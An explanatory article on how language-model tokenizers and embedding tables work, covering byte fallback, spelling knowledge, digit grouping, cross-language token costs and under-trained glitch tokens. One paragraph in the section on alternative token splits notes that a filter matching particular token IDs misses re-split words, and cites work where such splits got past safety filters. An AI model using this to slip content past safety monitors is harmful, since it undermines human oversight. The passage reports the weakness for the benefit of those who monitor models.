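If the vocabulary has no token for a character, the tokenizer uses tokens for its bytes instead. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, give an example from Gemini 2.5 Pro. French and Russian number formats can separate thousands with a thin space, as in "922 436,38", and Gemini's tokenizer splits that space into three single-byte tokens, for the bytes 226, 128 and 137. A program that decodes the tokens one at a time prints "�" for each, which looks like corrupted data even though the text is intact.

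A person can work out where each character begins because UTF-8 gives each range of byte values a different role. A byte below 128 is a complete character. Bytes from 192 to 223 start a two-byte character, 224 to 239 a three-byte one, and 240 to 247 a four-byte one. Bytes from 128 to 191 continue a character. In the sequence 226, 128, 137, the first byte starts a three-byte character and the other two complete it.

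An average of less than one character per token shows that the tokenizer is breaking characters up. Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025), in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, measured this average for cl100k_base on FLORES-200, a set of sentences that professionals translated into about 200 languages. Latin script averaged 2.61 characters per token, Tibetan 0.49 and Oriya, an Indian script, 0.40. Oriya letters take three bytes each, so a tokenizer that made every byte a token would average 0.33, only slightly less. The list of tokens for an Oriya text still decodes exactly to the original, but a person can't tell what most of the tokens stand for.

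### Letters inside a token

A token list shows letters because the program that printed it looked up the string for each ID, but the model receives only the IDs. In the toy model, "cat" enters as ID 0 and becomes (2, 0, 1), and no step computes those numbers from its letters. Changing "cat" to "xqz" in the vocabulary file would change nothing inside the model. To count the r's in "str", "aw" and "berry", a model must have learned that these tokens contain one, zero and two r's, respectively.

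Chatbots became notorious in 2024 for getting this count wrong, but frontier models no longer have this problem. Barolo writes that models couldn't get it right "until recently", and Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, treat miscounted letters as a past embarrassment. A model can get around the problem by writing the word out letter by letter, which makes each letter its own token, and then counting. The experiments below help explain how a model learns spelling, but they used smaller or older models, so they can't show how often a current chatbot miscounts.

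In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) tested whether a token's letters can be decoded from its embedding. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Half of the test tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score 50%. They also matched the lengths of the tokens with and without the letter, because a long token is more likely to contain any given letter. The probe scored 84.0% on GPT-J, 75.5% on GPT-2 and 66.7% on a small GPT-style model they trained themselves. On that small model, it scored 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters but only 62.3% for tokens of seven or more, which are the easiest for a person to read.

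To find out where this knowledge comes from, Sato and Sasano retrained the small model on altered text. In one version, they replaced every vocabulary entry with a fixed random string, which preserved grammar and meaning but broke the link between how words look and what they mean. The probe's score fell to 53.8%. Much of the knowledge therefore seems to come from related words having similar spellings.

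In another version they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred, which turned the text into noise. The score was still 58.2% with BPE tokens, but exactly 50% when each whole word was a token. The extra information comes from the merge rules. In the hand-worked example, the token "es" never comes right before the token "t", because the tokenizer would have joined them into "est". Gaps like this are clues to how tokens are spelled. In a further test with a specially designed tokenizer, the probe scored 62.4%, but only 50.1% once random substitutions had removed such patterns.

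A probe can't show whether the model uses the letters, but spelling information seems to help. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding spelling information to the embeddings improved results at every model size tested on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling. Ordinary training apparently doesn't teach models everything useful about letters.

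### One text, many valid splits

A tokenizer returns one split of a text, the *canonical* one, but the same vocabulary usually allows many others. With the 16-entry vocabulary from the hand-worked example, the tokenizer splits "lowest" into "low" and "est·". That vocabulary allows three ways to spell "low" (as "low", as "lo" and "w", or as three letters) and four ways to spell "est·", so "lowest" has 3 × 4 = 12 valid splits.

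Developers train most models only on canonical splits. If a model treated tokens as unrelated symbols, it could not interpret text split any other way. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks with three models trained to follow instructions. They kept the text the same but replaced the canonical split with either a random finer one or one token per character. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

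| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages overstate how much ability the weaker models keep, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo fell from 77.0% to 32.4% with one token per character. It kept 42% of its score, but 32.4% is not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Questions without answer choices are better evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 87.3% with the normal split and 78.8% with one token per character. It could hardly have scored that high without identifying the words that the letters spelled.

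Llama 3.1 8B can recognize a word split into unusual tokens, but it apparently treats the split as a misspelling. When Zheng and colleagues asked it to repeat such a word, correcting any typos, it succeeded 92.0% of the time. But when they showed it a correctly spelled word in an unusual split beside a real misspelling, it picked out the misspelling only 55.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This may also explain why versions without instruction training, which continue a text in its own style, responded to one-character tokens as if the text were misspelled, with nonsense such as "Yoou" and "haviin".

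Jain and colleagues tracked this ability during the training of OLMo 2 7B by comparing the hidden state at the end of a prompt under the canonical split with the hidden states under other splits. In the layers they plotted, except the last, the states became more similar during training, but a difference remained. The model therefore gradually learns to treat different splits as equivalent, partly because its early layers reassemble the pieces into words. The remaining difference affects the answers. On programming problems, some alternative splits led to correct solutions that the model missed with the canonical split.

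Splitting text into characters can even help. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and on matching code to a description from 68.6% to 82.9%. But even with every letter as a separate token, the model got more than a quarter of the counts wrong, which suggests that tokenization explains only part of the trouble with counting.

Other splits are also a security problem for anyone who monitors a model. A filter that looks for particular IDs will miss the same word split into other pieces. Jain and colleagues cite work by Geh and colleagues (2025) in which alternative splits kept enough of their meaning to get past safety filters. Such an attack needs direct access to the IDs, because a user who can send only text gets the canonical split.

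### How tokenizers group digits

Numbers are worth checking separately because tokenizers split them by very different rules. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early versions of Llama make every digit a token. OpenAI's open models and newer versions of Llama have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Arcee's Trinity models group them from the right, as people do when they write commas.

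Grouping from the right gives each token a fixed place value. From the left, the value of a group depends on how many digits follow it. In 1000 the token "100" stands for a thousand, and in 10000 it stands for ten thousand. An addition problem from Zheng and colleagues shows the effect:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 849 207 991 3 | 487 727 848 2 | 133 693 583 95 |
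| From the right | 8 492 079 913 | 4 877 278 482 | 13 369 358 395 |

Grouping the digits from the right makes the last groups 913 and 482. They add up to 1,395, which gives the last group of the answer (395) and a carry of 1. Grouping from the left makes the last groups 3 and 2, but the last group of the answer is 95, so the groups don't line up.

Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers. It solved 36.5% with its usual grouping and 70.2% when they regrouped the digits in the prompt from the right. Because the model and the text were the same in both runs, this is strong evidence that the grouping caused many of the errors. However, they tested a small model from 2024 without a calculator, and the effect depends on the length of the number, since nine-digit numbers have the same groups from either end.

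*TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, includes a measure of this alignment. For a number with d digits, the ideal cuts come after digit d − 3, d − 6 and so on, so 1234567 should be cut after the first and fourth digits. The measure combines precision (the share of actual cuts that are ideal) and recall (the share of ideal cuts that the tokenizer makes) into F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

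| Rule | Tokens | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threes from the left | 123 456 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threes from the right | 1 234 567 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single digits | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |

A perfectly consistent tokenizer can therefore get a middling score, so it makes sense to look at the splits too.

Commas in a number can force the tokenizer to group its digits correctly. Reddy and colleagues show that GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "922,436.38" into "922", ",", "436", "." and "38". Right-aligned grouping can be slow, however. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a first splitting pattern that took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits. Arcee replaced it with a three-stage procedure.

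Grouping also changes what the model has to compute. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains that a model with three-digit tokens must produce the whole answer to 347 + 231 in a single pass, while a model with single-digit tokens has to find only the next digit in each pass. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, with the input and the output each written as either single digits or whole numbers, and found that the output format accounted for most of the effect. This doesn't contradict the gain from regrouping a prompt, because the study compared different units and its models learned addition from scratch. A checker should still look at the tokens in a model's answer as well as those in the question.

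Models do worse at arithmetic when the digits are in scripts other than the usual 0 to 9. Reddy and colleagues wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 such scripts, and average accuracy fell by about 66% to 87% for the four large models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The models could usually convert the same digits into ordinary ones, so they recognized the symbols. In a statistical model that accounted for script, each additional token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. The scripts themselves had much larger effects, so unfamiliarity probably matters more than the number of tokens. Putting a table of matching digits in the prompt helped most.

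### The same sentence in other languages

The same content can take many more tokens in one language than in another. Researchers call the extra tokens a language needs, compared with a reference language such as English, its *token premium*. Providers charge by the token and models accept only a limited number at once, so people using a language with a high premium pay more for the same content and can fit less of it into the model's input.

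In 2026 the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) compared the main AI companies' tokenizers on FLORES-200. LILT, a translation company, is one of CLEAR's founding members (LILT, *Introducing CLEAR*, 2026). One of CLEAR's example sentences, "People should benefit from AI, regardless of the language they speak", takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic with GPT-5's tokenizer, according to Infobae's *Usar IA en ciertos idiomas cuesta hasta 17 veces más* (2026). Infobae attributes the Amharic figure to each character becoming two one-byte tokens. That can't be quite right, because Amharic characters take three bytes each, so one of the two tokens would have to hold two bytes.

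CLEAR graded each tokenizer by dividing the token count of its costliest language by that of its cheapest:

| Tokenizer | Costliest language ÷ cheapest | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (Meta's translation model) | 2.7 | A |
| Gemini and Gemma | 5.1 | B |
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 9.3 | D |
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss | 13.8 | F |

The worst model reached a ratio of 17. The baseline is whichever language needs the fewest tokens, though Infobae's headline presents the figure as a comparison with English. Because the grade depends only on the worst-served language, a model can score badly even if it handles the others well. GPT-5 comes first on another of CLEAR's measures, with 78% of languages needing fewer than twice as many tokens as the baseline. New versions don't always improve the ratio. It fell from 14.8 to 9.5 between Llama 3 and Llama 4 but rose from 10.5 to 13.1 between Qwen 3 and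 Qwen 3.6.

Wordiness explains little of the difference in token counts between languages. Shan, the wordiest language in the set, uses only 42% more characters than English. CLEAR found that script matters most. Asturian has few speakers, but its resemblance to Italian and other Romance languages keeps its token count down. Languages written in the Burmese, Tibetan and Khmer scripts are among those that need the most tokens.

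*The African Language Tax* (2026) measured 20 African languages with 11 tokenizers and found that all of them needed more tokens than English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median language needed 1.88 times as many. Amharic needed 7.4 times as many, and N'Ko, which has its own script, needed 8.92 times as many, so a context window that holds 100 pages of English holds about 11 pages of N'Ko. Gemma 4's tokenizer was the best for these languages, averaging 2.38 times as many tokens as English, compared with 3.31 times for cl100k_base. The ratios were almost identical on a second set of texts, SIB-200, but this adds little independent support because SIB-200 is built from sentences in the first set, FLORES.

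Competition for space in a shared vocabulary, where languages with little training text get few tokens, doesn't fully explain why some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, removed that competition by training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, for 97 languages in all. Wide differences remained even with the same vocabulary size and amount of data. Vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text before merging affected these differences, but the similarity between the training and test texts did not. Giving every language a larger vocabulary didn't solve the problem, but choosing a suitable size for each language reduced the differences significantly. Letting tokens cross spaces, which removes the limit set by word length, also helped.

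Comparing token counts across languages requires translations of the same text. Tokens per word, a common alternative, fails for languages that don't put spaces between words. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) counts 91 tokens per word for Japanese under GPT-2, but treats any stretch of text between spaces as a word, which in Japanese can be a whole sentence.

It is less clear how much the extra tokens worsen answers. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, for ten models and five subjects. More tokens went with lower accuracy in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training text, and the paper doesn't separate the two causes. The accuracy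 gap between English and the African languages was smallest for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, at 15 percentage points, compared with 26 for GPT-4o.

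## Giving each token a vector, and finding tokens that were never learned

After the tokenizer turns a text into token IDs, the model replaces each ID with a vector from its embedding matrix. Each vector still corresponds to a single token at this point, so the matrix seems like a natural place to look for meaning, and people can find a fair amount there. But training hardly changed the vectors of some tokens, even though anyone can read their strings.

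### Looking up a row

To embed the token with ID 3, the program copies row 3 of the embedding matrix, counting from 0. In the toy model that row belongs to " drink" and holds (1, 1, 0).

Textbooks often write the same step as a multiplication. The ID becomes a *one-hot vector*, which has one place for every vocabulary entry and contains a single 1, with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix E picks out one row:

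(0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) × E = (1, 1, 0)

Real programs skip the matrix multiplication. Llama 3 70B's embedding matrix has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers, so each token would require more than a billion multiplications, all but 8,192 of them by zero.

The one-hot form does help explain training. The rows start as random numbers, so at first "cat" is no more similar to "dog" than to any other token. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change to each number would affect the prediction error (the *gradient*) and moves the number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the gradient for "cat" is (0.5, −1, 0) and the step size is 0.1, its row changes from (2, 0, 1) to (1.95, 0.1, 1). A row that was only multiplied by zero had no effect on the error, so its gradient is zero. If "dog" wasn't in the batch, its row doesn't change.

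If the unembedding matrix is the same table, as in the toy model, researchers call the embeddings *tied*. Every row then changes at every training step, because the model scores every vocabulary entry whenever it makes a prediction.

### How word order enters

The lookup gives "cat" the same vector wherever it appears in the text. Attention doesn't add information about position, since a weighted sum is the same in any order. In the toy model, swapping "cat" and "s" wouldn't change the prediction after " drink".

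Older transformers solve this by adding a second learned vector, p, which depends only on the position i:

input at i = E[token at i] + pᵢ

But a person can't tell from the sum alone which part came from the token. If the position vector for the second place were (0, 0, −2), then "cat" in that place would enter the model as (2, 0, −1), which is the row for "dog". An exact match is very unlikely when vectors have thousands of numbers, but anyone comparing such inputs with the embedding matrix should subtract the position vector first.

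Most current models use *rotary encoding*, which leaves the embedding alone and changes the queries and keys inside attention. It takes the numbers of each query or key in pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns the point around the origin by an angle that grows with the position m:

(x, y) → (x cos mθ − y sin mθ, x sin mθ + y cos mθ)

As an example, let θ be 30° and let the query and the key both be (1, 0) before the rotation.

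| Query position | Key position | Rotated query | Rotated key | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 8 | 6 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.87 |

The first two rows have the same dot product because the tokens in each are two positions apart. So attention can use the distance between two tokens, wherever they are in the text. With only one angle, it couldn't distinguish a position 12 tokens back from the current one, since 12 × 30° is a full turn. Real models avoid this by giving each pair of numbers its own angle. Large angles separate neighbouring positions, and small angles separate distant ones.

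### A model with two-number embeddings

*Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) describes a transformer whose embeddings have only two numbers, so every token is a point on a flat chart. Its 12 tokens are the numbers from 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The training text is random, except that the token after a plus sign is always the most recent even number, as in "5 3 8 7 + 8". The model has one layer with one attention head, works on eight tokens at a time, and takes 10 to 15 minutes to train on a laptop.

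At the start, the 12 points are scattered randomly. The plus sign moves away from the numbers within the first few thousand of 20,000 training steps, and the even and odd numbers separate mostly between steps 5,000 and 10,000. In the finished model, the even numbers are well spaced at the top of the chart, the odd numbers are clustered tightly in the middle, and the plus sign is far from both.

This layout fits the rule, because the model has to reproduce the particular even number, so it must distinguish 4 from 8, but it never has to distinguish 3 from 7. Two tokens are therefore close together if they are interchangeable for the task, which is not quite the same as having similar meanings. With a rule about odd numbers, different tokens would presumably bunch together.

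The model adds position vectors to the token vectors. The eight position vectors lie in order along a line, from the first position at the bottom to the eighth at the top. Adding each one to each of the 12 token vectors gives 96 points. The three groups are still visible because the position vectors cover a smaller range than the token vectors.

A chart like this doesn't work for a full-size model. A flat picture of Llama 3 70B's embeddings keeps only two of 8,192 directions, which would hold about 0.02% of the variation if it were spread evenly. Real tables are less even, so a well-chosen picture keeps more, but two points that look close may still be far apart. Cosine similarities are also hard to judge by intuition from two dimensions. In a plane, two random directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5 a third of the time. In 8,192 dimensions, its size is typically about 1/√8,192, or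 0.011, so even 0.1 would be a strong sign that two vectors are related. Full-size embeddings also encode more kinds of information. The 12 tokens have only three roles, but an English word has a spelling, a grammatical class, several meanings and a typical subject area, all encoded in the same numbers.

### Neighbours, clusters and directions

The usual way to read a large table is to choose a token and list its nearest neighbours. Lennart Finke, who examined the embedding matrix of OpenAI's gpt-oss, remarked that such a search returns tokens with similar meanings. He gave no measurements, and the result depends on how one defines "nearest". Even the toy table gives different answers for "cat":

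| Token | Cosine similarity to "cat" | Dot product with "cat" | Cosine similarity after subtracting the average row |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.60 | 3 | 0.18 |
| "s" | 0.63 | 2 | 0.43 |
| " drink" | 0.63 | 2 | −0.43 |
| " milk" | 0.20 | 1 | −0.29 |

The token nearest to "cat" is "dog" by dot product, while "s" and " drink" tie by cosine similarity. The last column shows the result after removing what all six rows have in common, and there " drink" points away from "cat". The rows of a real table can also share a large common part, which can give two unrelated tokens a high cosine similarity. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports very high similarity between the rows of Google's Gemma models.

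People can also look for directions that mean something. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrices of three models. This method finds the direction that accounts for as much of a table as possible, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Miyashita listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores on each of the top 30 directions. Two of the models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, have tied embeddings, so their results also describe the input table. The coherence score below is the average cosine similarity among the 20 tokens.

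| Model | Tokens that score highest on one direction | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Words printed with the old "long s" | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "Ironically", "obviously", "needlessly" | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Korean characters | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | "INTERNAL", "VALID", "RESULT" | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | "Colours", "Ages", "Batteries" | 0.10 |

The groups are real, but their labels should be treated with caution. The Korean characters share a script but no particular meaning. Most of the other Qwen directions mix unrelated languages and subjects. One gpt-oss direction combines "auditor" with "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot", which Miyashita interprets as authority and its subversion, but someone else could probably find another theme in the same list. The method also doesn't test whether the model uses any of these directions.

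Single coordinates are harder still to read, because nothing in ordinary training encourages each one to have its own meaning. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, added a term to the training objective that rewards a coordinate for responding to a compact group of related inputs. When they applied it to a token embedding of Google's BERT, some coordinates came to represent years, kinship terms, place names or units of measurement. When they only required the coordinates to be non-negative, almost none did.

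### Whether the meaning sits in the embeddings

Vector arithmetic is the best-known evidence for the common view that a model's embedding matrix stores what words mean. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The same arithmetic works exactly in the toy table, where "dog" minus "cat" plus " milk" is (0, 2, −1), the vector for " water". But the number that makes this analogy work has no effect on what the toy predicts after "cats drink".

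An embedding also can't capture what a word means in a particular sentence, since the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share one row. The later layers have to work out the meaning from the context.

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested how much the embedding table needs to contribute by replacing its learned vectors with vectors made from pictures of the tokens. Bochkov drew each token in a standard font, resized the drawing to a square of, for example, 32 by 32 pixels, and listed the 1,024 pixel values. Bochkov then transformed each list using principal component analysis, a method closely related to singular value decomposition, and scaled the result to length 1. Training could change everything in the model except this table. Bochkov compared a half-billion-parameter model that used these frozen embeddings with one that had the same architecture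 and training text but ordinary, learned embeddings. The two models' error fell along nearly identical curves.

So a transformer can learn language without learning its embeddings. The pictures still distinguish the tokens, and the first layers can turn each picture into whatever vector the rest of the model needs, as a learned embedding table would.

Ordinary models train their embedding tables, so the experiment doesn't show that their embeddings lack meaning. Even the pictures carry some meaning. For example, "teach" and "teacher" look alike and have related meanings, and Sato and Sasano's probes suggest that this link between spelling and meaning is strong enough for models to learn from.

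Bochkov also reports that frozen embeddings improved reasoning, but the MMLU scores can't be evidence of this because both are worse than guessing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29%, and the other scored 11.37%. Both models were also very small by current standards and trained on only about 9 billion tokens.

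### Larger lookup tables

Some newer models give the lookup more to do. A name like "Alexander the Great" takes several tokens, and an ordinary transformer has to assemble it in its early layers every time it occurs. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that this wastes computation on something that a table could store. Their module, Engram, comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek and works in four steps:

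1. Merge token IDs whose strings differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 entries by 23%.
2. At each position, take the last few tokens as a group, for example the last two and the last three. Such a group is called an *n-gram*.
3. Convert each group into row numbers with several *hash functions*, which are fixed formulas, and fetch those rows from large learned tables.
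4. Multiply the result by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1, and add it to the residual stream.

The hash functions are necessary because 100,000 tokens can form 10 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own row. Some groups therefore share rows. Suppose a pair of tokens with IDs a and b uses row (a + 2b) mod 5 of one table and row (3a + b) mod 7 of another, where "mod" means the remainder after division. In the toy vocabulary, "s" followed by " drink" gets rows 3 and 2, and "cat" followed by " milk" gets rows 3 and 4. The two pairs share a row in the first table but not in the second, so the model can still tell them apart.

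The gate compares the current hidden state h with a key k computed from the fetched rows:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model rescales the vectors first. If the stored phrase doesn't fit the context, the gate's value is close to 0 and little of the phrase gets through.

Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model that uses Engram with a *mixture-of-experts* model, which runs only a few of its many subnetworks for each token. Both had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU (a test of knowledge), 5.0 on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks), 3.0 on HumanEval (programming) and 2.4 on MATH. On a test that asks for several facts hidden in a long text, it scored 97.0, compared with 84.2 for the other model. It is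 surprising that a lookup table helped more on BBH than on MMLU. Their explanation is that the early layers no longer have to rebuild fixed phrases, which leaves more of the network for everything else. In smaller test models, the best results came from giving the tables 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive on any given token, and replacing too many subnetworks with table rows made predictions worse.

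Some large models already use this design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables. These parameters fill 48 tables, one for each combination of two modules, three group lengths and eight hash functions, and each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) examines this model and one from Alibaba's Qwen family that uses the same kind of layer.

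These tables are harder to read than an embedding matrix because a row no longer corresponds to a single string. The gate is easier to read because it is one number. It tends to open at fixed phrases and at names that span several tokens, which gives a reader some idea of where the model relied on a stored phrase.

Google's Gemma 3n models (2025) enlarge the lookup differently, by giving each token a small extra vector for every layer in addition to its ordinary embedding. These *per-layer embeddings* can stay in slower memory, so a version with about 8 billion parameters needs roughly as much fast memory as an ordinary model with 4 billion. This comparison doesn't measure how much the extra vectors improve the answers.

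### SolidGoldMagikarp

In early 2023, researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the tokens of GPT models by their embeddings when they noticed some odd strings close to the average of all the vectors. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked an OpenAI model to repeat it, the model output "distribute". The string is the name of a Reddit user who posted in a forum where members count upwards, one number per post.

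The programmer Simon Willison described a similar case in GPT-4 a few months later. When asked to repeat " davidjl", which has its own token, the model produced "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token probably comes from a user of the same forum who had 163,477 posts there.

Names like these become tokens because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. If a name is common enough in the first collection, byte pair encoding gives it a token. If the name is then rare or missing in the second, the token's row stays close to its random starting point. A person can read the string easily, but the model has learned almost nothing about the token. Researchers call these *glitch tokens* or, more precisely, *under-trained tokens*.

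Other unlearned tokens are fragments left over from byte pair encoding, such as " TheNitrome" in GPT-2, which nearly always continues into " TheNitromeFan". Tokens for the byte values 245 to 255 also go unlearned, because those bytes never occur in valid UTF-8. Land and Bartolo traced several long unlearned tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that showed how long a variable name can be in Java.

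### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo, both then at the AI company Cohere, turned the search into a procedure that works on any model with public weights. It first sets aside tokens that hold only part of a character and tokens that can't occur in normal input. It finds the second kind by decoding each token to text, encoding the text again and checking whether the same ID comes back.

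The next step ranks the remaining tokens by how unusual their vectors are. If the embeddings aren't tied, the best sign is a short vector. Training programs commonly apply *weight decay*, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies a row by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, a row that received no other updates has only 5% of its original length. (Some programs don't apply weight decay to embeddings, or apply it only to the rows in use, so this sign is weaker for some models.)

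If the embeddings are tied, length is less useful. But every prediction pushes down the scores of all the wrong tokens, so tokens that are never correct all get pushed in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the rows of some tokens that are certainly unused, such as reserved placeholders, and measure how far each row is from this average u:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity(row, u)

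A small distance is suspicious.

The last step tests each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary on the model. Three prompts repeat the token many times, for example as the output of a device that always returns its input, so that a normal token would be very likely to come next. If the model gives the token a probability below 1% in all three, the token counts as under-trained.

Land and Bartolo checked the procedure on OLMo v1.7, whose training text is public. The tokens with unusual vectors were rare in that text. They found 191 tokens by running the repetition test on the whole vocabulary, and 175 of those (92%) by testing only the 2% with the most unusual vectors.

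| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

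Across the models tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of tokens were flagged as never learned. The test is strict, so it probably misses some.

The table also supports the explanation that tokens end up under-trained when the model's training text differs from the text used to build its tokenizer. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use nearly the same tokenizer. GPT-NeoX trained on the text used to build that tokenizer and has 10 under-trained tokens, while OLMo trained on other text and has 178. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training text and has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

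Developers can prevent much of this by building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training text. Multi-word tokens may also help. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two small models whose vocabularies had the same first 90%. The last 10% was more word fragments in one model and multi-word phrases in the other, and the model with phrases had far fewer suspicious vectors.

### What odd tokens say about training data

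The weights of closed models aren't public, but their vocabularies sometimes are. OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o and has kept it for later models, including GPT-5. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label all of its tokens that have more than two Chinese characters. The experts classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted, mostly with phrases from gambling and pornography sites. The researchers then trained a language model on the experts' labels and used it to label tokens in other developers' vocabularies.

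| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later | 773 | 46.6% |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 0.17% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% |

The 773 polluted tokens are only about 0.4% of the full vocabulary, so the 46.6% figure sounds more dramatic than it is. But the models do handle these tokens badly. GPT-4.1 could repeat 96.7% of the normal long Chinese tokens but only 51.7% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into smaller tokens, repeated all the phrases. This suggests that the problem comes from the tokens rather than the phrases.

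Token IDs also roughly indicate how common a string was, because byte pair encoding usually creates tokens for common strings first. From the IDs of one adult-film performer's name and three related tokens, the same study estimated that related pages make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this. The IDs also reflect the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. If developers cleaned the data between those two steps, that would explain both why these tokens exist and why the model can't repeat them.

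The cleaning can't have been complete. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, a 2025 post by Finke, used the public gpt-oss embeddings to choose odd tokens from the shared vocabulary and then asked GPT-5 what they meant. GPT-5 could explain some of the phrases from adult websites, so those phrases were almost certainly in its training data. Many of these tokens had unusually long vectors, so a search for short vectors would miss them. One reader objected that many factors affect an embedding's length, so it proves little without controlled experiments. That objection weakens conclusions drawn from vector length alone, but not the evidence from GPT-5's correct answers.

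### Newer models, and a repair from outside

The most recent large audit, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), found much higher numbers. It asked ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tasks on 11.9% to 19.5% of the tokens, and failed to repeat 6.8% to 9.6% of them.

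Tang and colleagues define failure more broadly than Land and Bartolo, so their higher count doesn't mean that the problem has grown tenfold since 2024. They count a token as failed if a single answer isn't an exact copy, whereas Land and Bartolo require a probability below 1% after many repetitions. The difference is clearest in two closely related models. Llama 3 8B had 556 failures in the older test, and Llama 3.1 8B had 11,733 in the newer one. Many of the tokens in the larger count are probably well trained but awkward to copy, and a miscounted letter is weak evidence about whether training reached a token.

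The failures can still affect ordinary users. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but described "fortawesome", which is a single token, as a game about building forts.

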